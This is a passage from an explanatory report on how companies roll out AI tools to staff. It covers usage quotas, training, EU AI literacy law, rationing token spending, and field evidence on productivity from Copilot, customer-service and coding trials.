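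Those who complied mostly did only what the quota required. Among active users, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. The researchers had the full text of every query and used a language model to judge whether each was about work. On a sample of 1,000 queries, the model's judgments agreed closely with those of three people. About 31% of all queries were personal, off-task or exact repeats of something the employee had already asked that month. The amount of padding could be higher, because pointless questions that sound like work were counted as work. However, some repeats were probably attempts to get a better answer.

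In July 2025, after complaints about the time the quota took, headquarters cut it to 100. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches took the memo as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 still enforced the old quota in December. Because branches switched at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare staff in branches that had switched with staff doing the same jobs in branches that had not.

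Switching away from the higher quota cut the average employee's monthly total by 29 queries, or 30%, and 26 of those were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than three a month, a change too small to distinguish from zero, though a loss of about 12 a month is also consistent with the data. Queries with the highest job-relevance score rose by 11.5 a month.

Monthly sales rose by 7% after the switch among more than 500 sales staff, the only group whose individual results the researchers could see. This is the least certain estimate in the study because the sales staff worked in only eight branches, and its plausible range is about 1% to 14%. Saved time alone is unlikely to explain the increase. At two minutes a query, 29 fewer queries save about an hour a month. That hour may have been especially valuable because the padding was concentrated in the last days of the month, when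 salespeople are often trying to close deals. The branches that acted quickly on a vague memo may also have improved other things at about the same time. Sales in the two groups of branches had moved in parallel before the switch, but that does not rule out this explanation.

Amazon's leaders, by contrast, closed the leaderboard but kept using the metrics. In October 2026 the company published a memo to its software engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. "We are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are", the leaders wrote of token counts and similar measures, as quoted in Tilo (2026), *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. They argued that the metrics have nevertheless tracked the results that matter, and that engineers should consider them when thinking about their careers.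 Managers are to look closely at the teams in the bottom tenth for AI use to learn why their use is low, and at those in the top tenth to check that they deliver more. The company wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

A correlation between AI use and results is a weak defence of the target. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner, in which case pushing weak teams to use more tokens would raise the metric without improving results. Checking the top tenth for wasted effort is sounder, because it treats a high count as a reason to ask questions. Engineers whose work gains nothing from AI are to document why and tell their manager, which the memo describes as a finding rather than a failing. Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that the same engineers may land in the bottom tenth that managers are watching. If so,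 many will not report the finding, and executives will go on believing that the tools work everywhere.

Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, has dropped a plan to evaluate staff on their AI use and says he won't force anybody, according to DESIblitz. The Chinese study does not show that he is right, because it compared a high quota with a lower one and the company never removed the quota. The study does support a modest use of compulsion, since an order can get thousands of people to open a tool they had ignored. Most of that effect came in the first month, and after that a high quota produced mainly padding. A company could therefore require everybody to try the assistant for a month on a task from their own job, then stop counting how much they use it.

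## How access and training are rolled out to the whole workforce

Ordering employees to use AI achieves little if the tool can't read the files they work with, or if nobody has shown them what it gets wrong. Companies choose the tools, decide who gets them first, connect them to company data, train staff, give staff somewhere to ask for help and then measure use, roughly in that order and with some overlap. In 2026, rising bills made many companies reconsider which tools they could afford to give everybody.

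### One tool or several

Hitachi, a Japanese industrial conglomerate with nearly 290,000 employees, has no AI tool that all of them use, as Kell reports in *Hitachi's CIO says the Japanese conglomerate's enterprise AI strategy isn't one-size-fits-all* (2026). Bala Krishnapillai, CIO of its Americas division, sorts the tools into three groups. The first is everyday assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, which summarise emails and meetings and translate, a useful function in a group with 607 subsidiaries. The second is job-specific tools for people like designers or sales staff, which Krishnapillai's team evaluates with the business leaders who want them. The third is coding assistants for developers, on which Hitachi works closely with Anthropic.

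By contrast, Pearson, an education company, began by giving every employee a Copilot licence, according to Kell's *How CIOs and CHROs are working together to reimagine work* (2026). (A CHRO is a chief human resources officer.) It then added specialised tools where a return seemed likely, such as AI agents that now handle 63% of its customer service cases. The American bank Citi built two general assistants. Citi Assist answers questions about the bank's policies and procedures, and Citi Stylus works on documents.

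A company with a single assistant negotiates one contract, runs one security review and can show everybody the same screen in training. But a general assistant may be mediocre at the tasks a particular team cares about, and that team will want something else. A company with several tools, like Hitachi, has to teach each tool separately and can use a company-wide course only for what applies to all of them, such as which data may go into a tool and how to check an answer.

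### Who gets access first

Citi rolled out its AI tools country by country. The first wave, in December 2024, gave about 140,000 employees in eight countries access, according to CDO Magazine's *Citigroup Launches AI Tools for 140,000 Employees Across 8 Countries* (2024), though Citi (2025) later counted Hungary among the first 11 countries. By September 2025 the tools had reached more than 175,000 people in 80 countries and jurisdictions, according to Ryan's *Citi AI Enters 80 Markets and Counting* (2025). On average, about 17,500 people gained access in each of the first eight countries, and fewer than 500 in each of the next 72.

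That order makes sense because much of the work of launching in a country is the same however many people work there. Lawyers have to check its data protection and banking rules, and sometimes the company has to consult a works council. If clearing one country costs, say, $200,000, Citi would have spent about $11 per user in the first wave and about $400 per user afterwards. Staff in small offices wait longest, and some will use a public chatbot in the meantime.

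Other companies roll out access one department at a time, or give licenses to whoever asks. Volunteers make good use of scarce licenses, but their results will make the tool look more useful than it would be for other employees, because they wanted it. A company that can't supply everybody at once could instead choose the order at random within each department. This costs almost nothing, and the employees still waiting form a comparison group, which most companies later wish they had.

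### Connecting the company's data

A general assistant has no information about a company's customers until someone connects it to the systems that hold their records. After a century of acquisitions, Hitachi had customer records in more than 150 databases, and an accurate analysis for a sales proposal could take weeks. Hitachi bought software from Appian that links the databases without moving their contents into a new one.

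If a salesperson asks what Hitachi has sold to a railway company in the past five years, linking software of this kind queries each database, works out which records describe the same customer, and passes them to the program that writes the answer. Matching records is hard because one customer may appear under three spellings and a former name. The software also has to apply the salesperson's access rights to every database, or the answer may include prices that only another division should see. These controls matter more with AI agents, which may look for data in places nobody planned for, as Appian's chief executive, Matt Calkins, points out.

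Hitachi and Appian report a 40% efficiency gain for the sales and marketing team and a 20% cut in operating costs. These figures are weak evidence of the size of the gain, because Appian sells the software, Hitachi chose it, and "efficiency" could mean several things. Their account of the weeks of delay that the project was meant to remove is more believable.

### A short course for everyone

In September 2025 Citi gave its staff 60 days to take a course on prompting, the skill of writing instructions for an AI tool (HR Grapevine, 2025). The course adjusts to what each person already knows, and takes beginners about 30 minutes and experts about 10. Citi required it of the roughly 180,000 people with access to its AI tools, but did not require them to use AI in their daily work (HR Dive, 2025). The bank's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told the Washington Post that she thinks compulsory training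 makes the technology less intimidating (cited in Fortune, 2026).

The course costs little for the number of people it reaches. If 180,000 people each spend 10 to 30 minutes on it, it takes 30,000 to 90,000 working hours, or $1.8 million to $5.4 million at an illustrative $60 an hour. Seats for the same people at $30 a month each would cost about $65 million a year, so a company that bought them could make the course several times longer without changing the total much.

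Citi's half-hour course can show staff how to give the assistant context, ask for a particular format and correct a poor first answer, but it is too short to teach an analyst how the assistant goes wrong on loan documents. Citi describes the course as part of continuing training and offers staff further instruction, according to Fortune (2025).

Since 2024, JPMorgan Chase has trained every new employee in AI, including prompting, as part of compulsory induction. Training at induction is easy to enforce because new staff have to complete it before they settle into the job, but on its own it would reach a workforce slowly. If a tenth of the staff are new each year, fewer than a third will have taken it after three years, and the people it misses are the most experienced.

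### Courses by role, and sessions for managers

Role-specific training starts from a job's own documents and errors. In its guidance *AI literacy*, the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that oversees much of the EU's AI Act, suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the particular systems a company uses and their legal status, and finally training people for each role. At the hypothetical insurer, the last stage could reuse the test from the pilot. The trainer plants omissions in ten summaries of medical files, asks the assessors to find them, and goes through the ones they missed. An assessor who has missed the omissions in four of the ten summaries will probably read the next one more carefully than an assessor who has been shown a slide about accuracy.

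Managers need their own sessions because they decide whether staff may spend an hour practising and whether AI-assisted work is good enough to send. Gallup found that senior leaders use AI far more than middle managers do, so leaders who order a rollout may overestimate how well middle managers understand AI. In the experiments led by Samuel Meyers, supervisors tended to mark work down merely because its author admitted to using AI, so a session for managers would cover how to avoid this when reviewing work.

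Some companies prefer practice to courses. Ralliant, which makes precision instruments, wants everyone, including senior leaders, to learn by experimenting. It sets up councils of technology and HR staff to work out where AI fits into existing work and share what they find. Employees who practice on a real task finish with something useful and know enough about the subject to notice a mistake. Without guidance, however, people tend to repeat the first method that worked.

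Companies may most need to teach skills other than AI. Intuit's new engineers already know how to use AI coding tools, but some are less good at working with other people, which the company addresses in a boot camp lasting several weeks.

### Volunteers in each team

Companies often train a few enthusiasts and ask them to help nearby colleagues. Citi started its programme in early 2024 and had about 4,000 volunteers by January 2026, according to Briefly's *Citi has quietly built a 4,000-person internal AI workforce*, a summary of a Business Insider report. Most are "accelerators", who help within their own units, and a group of 25 to 30 "champions" leads them. The tools are available to 182,000 employees, so there is about one volunteer for every 45 users. The volunteers come from operations, risk and customer support as well as technology, according to AI News' *The quiet work behind Citi's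 4,000-person internal AI rollout* (2026). A group in Hungary supports colleagues in 18 countries.

A nearby colleague is easier to ask than a help desk and already knows what the team does. The volunteers also pass complaints to the people who build the tools. A clerk who finds that Citi Assist quotes an outdated travel policy can tell an accelerator, who knows which team can fix it. Citi counts this feedback among the programme's purposes.

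Nobody bills for the volunteers' help, but it takes time away from their own departments' work. Some of Citi's volunteers give three to five hours a week. If a quarter of the 4,000 gave four hours, they would supply the work of about 100 full-time trainers. Volunteers also appear where people are already keen. A department with no enthusiasts, which probably needs help most, may have nobody to ask unless its manager picks someone and reduces that person's other work.

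### Who runs the programme

At Citi, the team that manages the delivery and adoption of generative AI is part of the chief technology officer's organisation, according to the job advertisement *IT Project Senior Manager*. Technology departments know when a tool changes and can see who uses it. HR departments have the course system, the training records and experience of getting thousands of people to finish something by a deadline. Either can run a programme badly on its own. An HR team may keep teaching a screen that the supplier has replaced, while engineers may teach features to people who want to know whether they can still trust last month's report.

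Most large companies therefore share the work. Intuit's chief technology officer, Alex Balazs, spends about a third of his time with the HR team, partly to decide which skills to teach existing staff and which to hire for. At Pearson, the two chiefs jointly decide which tasks AI should not take over, including final hiring decisions. A chief AI officer or council, where one exists, would naturally set the content that everybody has to know, since that content restates the AI use policy.

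Firms also use outside teachers to fill gaps in their own training. Wells Fargo, for example, trained 4,000 employees through a Stanford University programme. Suppliers of AI tools offer courses too, which usually cover their own product's features well but give less guidance on when a customer should use a cheaper product.

### Completion, regular use and skill

The way companies report training figures makes it easy to confuse completion, regular use and skill. Completion means a person finished a course, regular use means they work with the tool about once a week, and skill means their work is better or faster as a result. A company can have high completion but little regular use or skill.

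Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI in 2025, as Burleigh reported, and still had to push its senior staff to use the tools.

At Citi, Fraser put adoption of the bank's own AI tools above 70% in January 2026. Adoption can mean anything from daily use to a single attempt, and the number of prompts suggests that many people rarely used the tools. Staff sent more than 6.5 million prompts in 2025 up to late September, which is about 37 for each of 175,000 people, or four a month. Some of them had only just received the tools and a minority used them heavily, but the typical employee was clearly not relying on them every day. The prompt count predates the compulsory course, which may have increased use since.

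Bank of America reported in April 2025 that more than 90% of its 213,000 employees used AI tools in their daily work. Seven months later, 12% of American workers used generative AI daily, according to data Allen compared. Banks are ahead of most employers, but probably not by that much. Bank of America may well count older kinds of AI, or any use at all within a long period. A usage figure is hard to interpret unless it specifies the tool, the period and the minimum use that counts.

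Skill is the hardest of the three to measure, as a case at KPMG Australia shows. In July 2025 a partner taking an internal course on AI uploaded its reference manual to an AI tool and used the tool to help answer an exam question. The firm's software detected this in August, according to Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026). KPMG fined the partner, a registered company auditor, A$10,000 and ordered a retake, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). The firm had caught 28 staff using AI in internal exams since July, but that number doesn't give the rate of cheating because it excludes anyone the software missed.

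The partner had shown some ability to use AI but had broken the rules on company documents. An exam question whose answer is in the manual tests whether someone can find a passage, which AI tools can do in seconds. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the largest accounting body in the world, stopped holding remote exams late in 2025 because it could no longer keep up with cheating.

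Better tests let people use AI and measure how well they use it. An examiner could give an auditor an AI-written memo with five errors in it and 20 minutes to correct it. Such tests cost more to write and mark, and companies would have to replace them often because people share the answers. For most staff, a manager would learn more from reading a sample of their real work three months after the course than from any exam. A certificate is useful mainly to an employee who wants to show it to a new employer, or to a company that has to prove to a customer that the training took place.

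### What EU law requires

Companies that use AI in the European Union have a legal duty to develop their staff's AI literacy, which the AI Act defines roughly as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has applied to companies that make or use AI systems, whatever the level of risk. Its original text, which Data Protection Report (2025) quotes, required them to ensure, "to their best extent", that employees and anyone else operating AI for them, including contractors, had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy.

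Nobody defined "sufficient", and companies selling courses and certificates benefited from the uncertainty. In its 2025 guidance, the European Commission declined to prescribe a course but warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions would often not be enough.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The EU's lawmakers kept the duty but weakened it. Since 27 July 2026 companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know, where they use the systems and whom the systems affect. Under the adopted regulation, companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The lawmakers said a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small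 ones most.

The new text of Article 4 of the EU AI Act mainly removes the risk that an authority will fault a company simply because one employee turns out to know too little. Lawyers have described the change as a move from a duty to achieve a result to a duty to make an effort (Clemens, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 4*). That overstates it a little, because the words "to their best extent" already made the old duty partly one of effort.

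National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026, a power they gained at almost the same time as the duty was softened. Under the Commission's guidance, as Clemens quotes it, penalties are possible, and action is more likely when an incident can be traced to a lack of training. The Bundesnetzagentur also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

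The German regulator recommends that a company record what it taught, for how long and to whom, and repeat the training when the systems change. It doesn't ask for standard courses, outside certificates or an AI officer. The regulator also advises companies to consider the risks of each system in its setting, so a course on prompting alone would probably fall short. Staff who use a chatbot to write advertisements, one of the Commission's examples, should know that it can invent facts.

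The Act's separate requirement that competent, trained people oversee high-risk systems begins to apply in December 2027. A training attendance record would be weak evidence that a firm meets it.

### When the bills arrived

In 2025 the usual problem in a rollout was that too few people used the tools, but by the spring of 2026 many companies found that their engineers were using them too much. Coding agents consume far more tokens than chat assistants, and suppliers were moving from flat subscriptions to charging by use. The software company Atlassian's monthly AI spending rose from about $5 million in August 2025 to more than $15 million in May 2026, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉设AI支出上限，企业开始收紧员工AI使用成本* ("Tesla caps AI spending as companies tighten the cost of employees' AI use", 2026). Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding by April, according to Zhang's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* ("From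 token race to token saving").

Companies that had been urging staff to use more AI began to ration it. Meta and AT&T restricted some employees' use (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026), and Amazon set token limits soon after closing its leaderboard. Even Microsoft, which sells AI tools, introduced new limits in August (Moore, *Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for*, 2026). Apple lowered its existing cap on employees' AI spending in the autumn (Tilo, *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*, 2026).

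The simplest spending limit is a fixed sum per person. Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month for each tool. Since 6 July Tesla has allowed $200 a week, after some software engineers ran up weekly bills of several thousand dollars. Such a cap makes the total predictable, since 10,000 engineers at $200 a week can't cost more than $104 million a year. It also applies however useful the work is, so an engineer whose agent is rewriting an important system has to stop at the same amount as one whose agent is making no progress.

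Citi instead temporarily switched off its most expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 24 June, after its suppliers began charging by use that month, according to Nolan's (2026) *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*, which draws on reporting by the news site 404 Media. Citi's employees share a single pool of credits, so a few heavy users can use up what everyone else depends on. The bank had first asked staff to avoid costly models unless they needed them, but employees had little reason to change because they would bear the inconvenience themselves while the savings went to the pool.

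According to a leaked memo discussed in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), Accenture centrally funds Anthropic's Claude at $29 per person a month, and anything above that needs approval and a project budget. Some staff had been spending up to $1,000 a month. Accenture denies having set a firm limit and describes the $29 as an illustration of one part of its funding.

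Waterschoot thinks a base allowance for everyone plus project money is close to the right design, and it does leave the decision to somebody who knows what the work is worth. It is weaker for learning, because a consultant between projects has time to practise but no budget to charge it to. The arrangement also fits awkwardly with Accenture's use of log-ins in promotion decisions, although logging in every day costs very little.

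Hitachi and Samsara set looser limits for the staff who use AI most. Hitachi puts no restrictions on departments such as research and development, and holds managers elsewhere accountable for their teams' spending. Samsara's caps apply to some non-technical staff. Kell quotes its CIO, Stephen Franchetti, as admitting that "it took us a while to settle on the right caps".

### Teaching people to choose a cheaper model

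Rationing has led companies to teach staff how to choose a model. Less than a year after its prompting course, Citi was sending staff guidance on which model to use for which task. It recommended the cheaper GPT-5.3-Codex for simple questions and generating code, and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 for decisions about how to structure a system. Yum Brands has also added training on choosing a model. Its chief digital and technology officer, Jim Dausch, estimates that basic models could handle up to 95% of staff's AI requests.

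If Dausch is right, the savings are large. For example, if a strong model costs $1 per task and a basic one 10 cents, running a thousand tasks on the strong model costs $1,000. Sending 950 of them to the basic model instead cuts the bill to $145.

The calculation leaves out mistakes. If the basic model fails on some tasks that the strong one would have got right, and each failure costs $10 in the form of ten minutes of an employee's time, the $855 saving disappears after 86 failures, or about 9% of the 950 tasks. Above that rate, the cheap model costs the company more than it saves. The break-even rate is lower if employees do not notice the failures and send the work on, so a company that teaches staff to choose cheap models also has to teach them to recognise a bad answer.

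Software can choose the AI model for employees, a decision most of them find tedious. In June 2026 Factory, which makes AI tools for developers, released a router that automatically sends simple tasks to cheaper models. Microsoft and Databricks sell "gateways" that monitor spending and enforce limits. Because a router assesses only the text of a task, it can't account for what depends on the answer. "Summarise this letter" is an easy request whether the letter is a lunch invitation or a medical report that decides a claim. Companies can let employees override the router, but employees then need some of the training the companies hoped to avoid.

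Some firms don't ration AI. According to Zhang, Databricks sets no limit on its engineers' AI budgets because it believes people who use AI well should have as much as they want. Databricks sells AI infrastructure, so it may worry less about the bill than firms in other industries would, but its argument is reasonable. A cap is counterproductive if it stops work that is worth more than the tokens. As an illustration, if an engineer costs $15,000 a month and produces work worth that much, spending up to Uber's limit on one tool pays for itself if it raises the engineer's output by 10%. Spending up to Tesla's limit requires an increase of about 6%.

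## What access to AI tools does to employees' output

Researchers testing AI tools inside companies have found gains in some jobs well above the roughly 10% that would justify Uber's spending limit. In other jobs they have found gains of about 1% and, in one well-known case, a loss. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual gain at 15% to 30% in field experiments and 20% to 60% in controlled ones. Controlled experiments give higher figures partly because researchers pick a task that suits the tool and tell people to use it. An employee with a new licence has to work out where the tool helps, and may not make the effort.

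### Copilot in 66 firms

The main randomised trial of an office assistant ran between September 2023 and October 2024 and is reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. A lottery gave half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word and the meeting software Teams and at the time used OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, used the software's logs of when people read email, joined meetings and edited documents, rather than asking people how much time they had saved.

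More than 90% of the people with a licence tried Copilot, but the average person used it in only 41% of the weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% of licence holders at the start and settled at about 37%. Use varied much more between firms, from 6.3% of weeks at one to 75% at another. A person's employer predicted their use more than twice as well as their earlier email, meeting and document habits did. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training or management explains the differences between firms. They could not observe either, but other trials vary them on purpose.

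Before the trial, participants spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A licence cut that by 1.3 hours on average, counting people who didn't use it. For those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. That estimate is the 1.3-hour average divided by the share of people who became regular users because of the licence, about 36%, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. The logs also measure email time from when someone opens a message, so they may miss time spent reading a summary in Copilot's separate chat window.

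Regular users replied to about as many conversations as before and gained nearly four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least 30 minutes. Average meeting time did not change, although people used Copilot in Teams more than anywhere else. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which reported on the trial when it covered 56 firms, found as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as firms where it rose.

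Their explanation is that people can change how they handle email on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. Only about 12% of the typical participant's close colleagues had Copilot. Participants with more Copilot users around them did not behave very differently, but even in that group only 37% of colleagues had it, so the trial could not show what happens when a whole department has it.

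Regular users took about three days (25%) less to finish documents they wrote with colleagues, but they did not complete more documents overall. The logs do not record what people did with the hours they saved on email, so the trial measured a change in how they worked rather than a rise in output.

### Customer service

Customer service is easier to study because companies already record how long each conversation takes, how the customer rates it and whether the customer has to come back. In the best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies, using a version of OpenAI's GPT from before ChatGPT. Agents who had it resolved 15% more issues an hour, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). The company introduced the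 assistant gradually and did not assign it at random, so the result depends on comparing agents who had it with agents still waiting for it.

Alibaba used a lottery to decide which recently hired customer service agents on its shopping site, Taobao, would get an AI assistant based on its own Qwen models. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 agents had the assistant and 3,045 worked without it. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and the agent could send, edit or ignore the text. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that access cut the time to identify a problem by 7.9%, shortened whole chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change.

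These gains are small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that chats would be 4.1% shorter if agents always used the suggestions than if they never did. The assistant also helped with a short part of the job, identifying the problem, which took 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. A 7.9% saving there is about three seconds. In the business support that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, conversations were longer and more technical, and finding the answer was a larger part of the work.

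Repeat contacts stayed the same because Alibaba's rules on which refunds and exchanges an agent may offer did not change during the trial. A customer who wants a refund that the rules forbid will come back however quickly and politely the agent refuses. A company could therefore conclude that the tool improved service or that it did nothing, depending on whether it looked only at ratings or only at repeat contacts.

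In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent that talked to customers directly, which it had built that May around a large language model. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 17-day trial, in which 302 of the 647 workers supervised the agent. Only standard requests, about 6% of all chats, were suitable for it. The average duration of those chats fell by 16.8%, but ratings also fell, by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts again did not change.

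The AI agent finished 35% of its chats alone, and these took 65% less time than similar chats with a person. Customers rated them 0.86 points lower but were no more likely to come back, so customers seem to have disliked the style of the conversation more than the outcome. In another 44% of chats, monitoring software detected that the request was beyond the agent's abilities and called in the supervisor. Those chats took 19% longer than they would have if a person had handled them from the start, with no loss of quality.

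The worst results came when the software called in a supervisor because the customer was already annoyed. These chats were 41% longer, ratings fell by 0.93 points, and repeat contacts rose by six percentage points. The supervisors also put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that they were called in too late, since supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and did less badly. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because it compares chats matched on characteristics such as the issue and the customer's history, and matching cannot identify customers who would have become angry with anybody.

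Ratings for the chats that supervisors handled personally rose by 0.09 points, and those chats became 1.8% shorter, apparently because supervisors switched between conversations less often. Pay may also have contributed, since Alibaba paid a quality bonus on these chats but paid for the agent's chats by number alone. Across all chats, the agent saved 3.2% of chat time without a significant change in ratings.

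### Programmers

In three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 software developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to Cruces and colleagues. The assistant was an early GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next lines of code and ran on OpenAI models older than GPT-4. Other field experiments found no significant change in the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before merging.

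METR, a research group that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly chose, for each task, whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) recounts that the developers had believed AI was speeding them up. The sample was small, and it was unusual because the developers knew their code so well that they had little to learn from an assistant.

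METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first study and 4% less for the new recruits, but the confidence intervals for both estimates include no change. METR considers the new data unreliable because an increasing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

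The tasks that developers withheld from METR's trial are the ones on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, eight on which AI saves 5% of the time and two on which it saves 90%. The average saving is 22%, but the measured saving would be only 5% if the developer withheld the last two. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the gain, but cannot say by how much. It had also cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them another reason not to take part.

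The best 2026 evidence on coding agents comes from company records rather than random assignment. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI. They used the output of engineers who never tried the agents to forecast what adopters would have produced without them. From 5 January to 29 April, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than forecast, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain. Everyone already had an older version of Copilot in their code editor, so the gain is relative to earlier AI.

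However, engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, and one who starts a large project in January has reasons both to try an agent and to merge more code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no effect when they applied the same method to an invented start date in October 2025, which makes a lasting difference between the groups unlikely but doesn't rule out a new one in January. They also found that engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they used none. Busy weeks would produce that pattern even if agents had no effect, and the researchers treat it as an association. All three researchers work for Microsoft, and the estimated gain from Microsoft's own agent was about twice that from its rival.

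Pull requests are also an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete code, by 140% once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

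The researchers attribute this to the people who still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For illustration, let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both set at 1 before AI, and give them equal weight. Finished output is then

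*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. Under these assumptions, a company gains very little from a faster coding agent until it also speeds up review.

### Reported minutes and finished work

The British government's trial of Copilot produced one of the most widely repeated figures on AI at work. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, and users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Over 21 working days that is about nine hours, worth $546 at an illustrative $60 an hour, or 18 times the price of a $30 monthly licence. This estimate holds only if users judged their time correctly and spent the saved minutes on something useful. The trial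 had no comparison group and did not measure output.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, evaluated its own 1,000 licences more closely. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week in November, licence holders kept a diary of each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Analysts counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person did not use the result, or did the task only because Copilot made it possible, so 20 minutes spent making an unneeded picture counted as minus 20 minutes.

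The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found that staff using Copilot saved small amounts of time on most tasks, especially writing, but lost time on scheduling and generating images. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that slides took seven minutes less to make but were worse and needed correcting. The evaluation found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without a licence had not noticed any improvement. Even so, 72% of the participants who kept diaries were satisfied with the tool.

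This is weaker evidence against Copilot than the headline suggests. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary, the evaluators interviewed just six colleagues without a licence, and nobody counted the department's output, which is hard to do for briefings and policy advice. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) notes that the time savings were also self-reported. The Business and Trade evaluators also asked whether the time saved had led to anything, and found no sign that it had.

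The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 of its own Copilot users and 2,535 non-users. After adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. This is not comparable with the 26-minute figure above, because it is evidently an average per task across eight routine tasks. Two of those tasks, searching for information and writing email, showed savings of 26 and 25 minutes on their own. Somebody who did all eight every day would save about two and a half hours, which is hard to believe. The estimate may also be biased because licences went to people who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them.

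Self-reports are sometimes plausible. In the trial at 66 firms, the logs showed that the average licence holder saved about 15 minutes a day on email alone, so a saving of 26 minutes across all tasks is possible. Programmers seem to misjudge more. METR's first group got the direction of the effect wrong, and in a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Participants gave lower estimates of the increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates have been, gave the lowest answers of any group.

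AI can triple the speed of one part of a job while raising total output by much less. If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the week's work takes 80% of the time it did, and output can rise by 25%. That is close to what Microsoft's records show. The engineer remembers the afternoon when an agent did a day's coding, but meetings and reviews still take as long as before.

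### Who gains most

Most early studies found that AI helped the least skilled workers most. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, new and weaker customer support agents resolved 30% to 34% more issues an hour, while the most experienced barely improved. Less experienced software developers also gained more in Cui's experiments. In an experiment with 758 BCG consultants on set tasks, AI improved the work of the weaker half by 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%.

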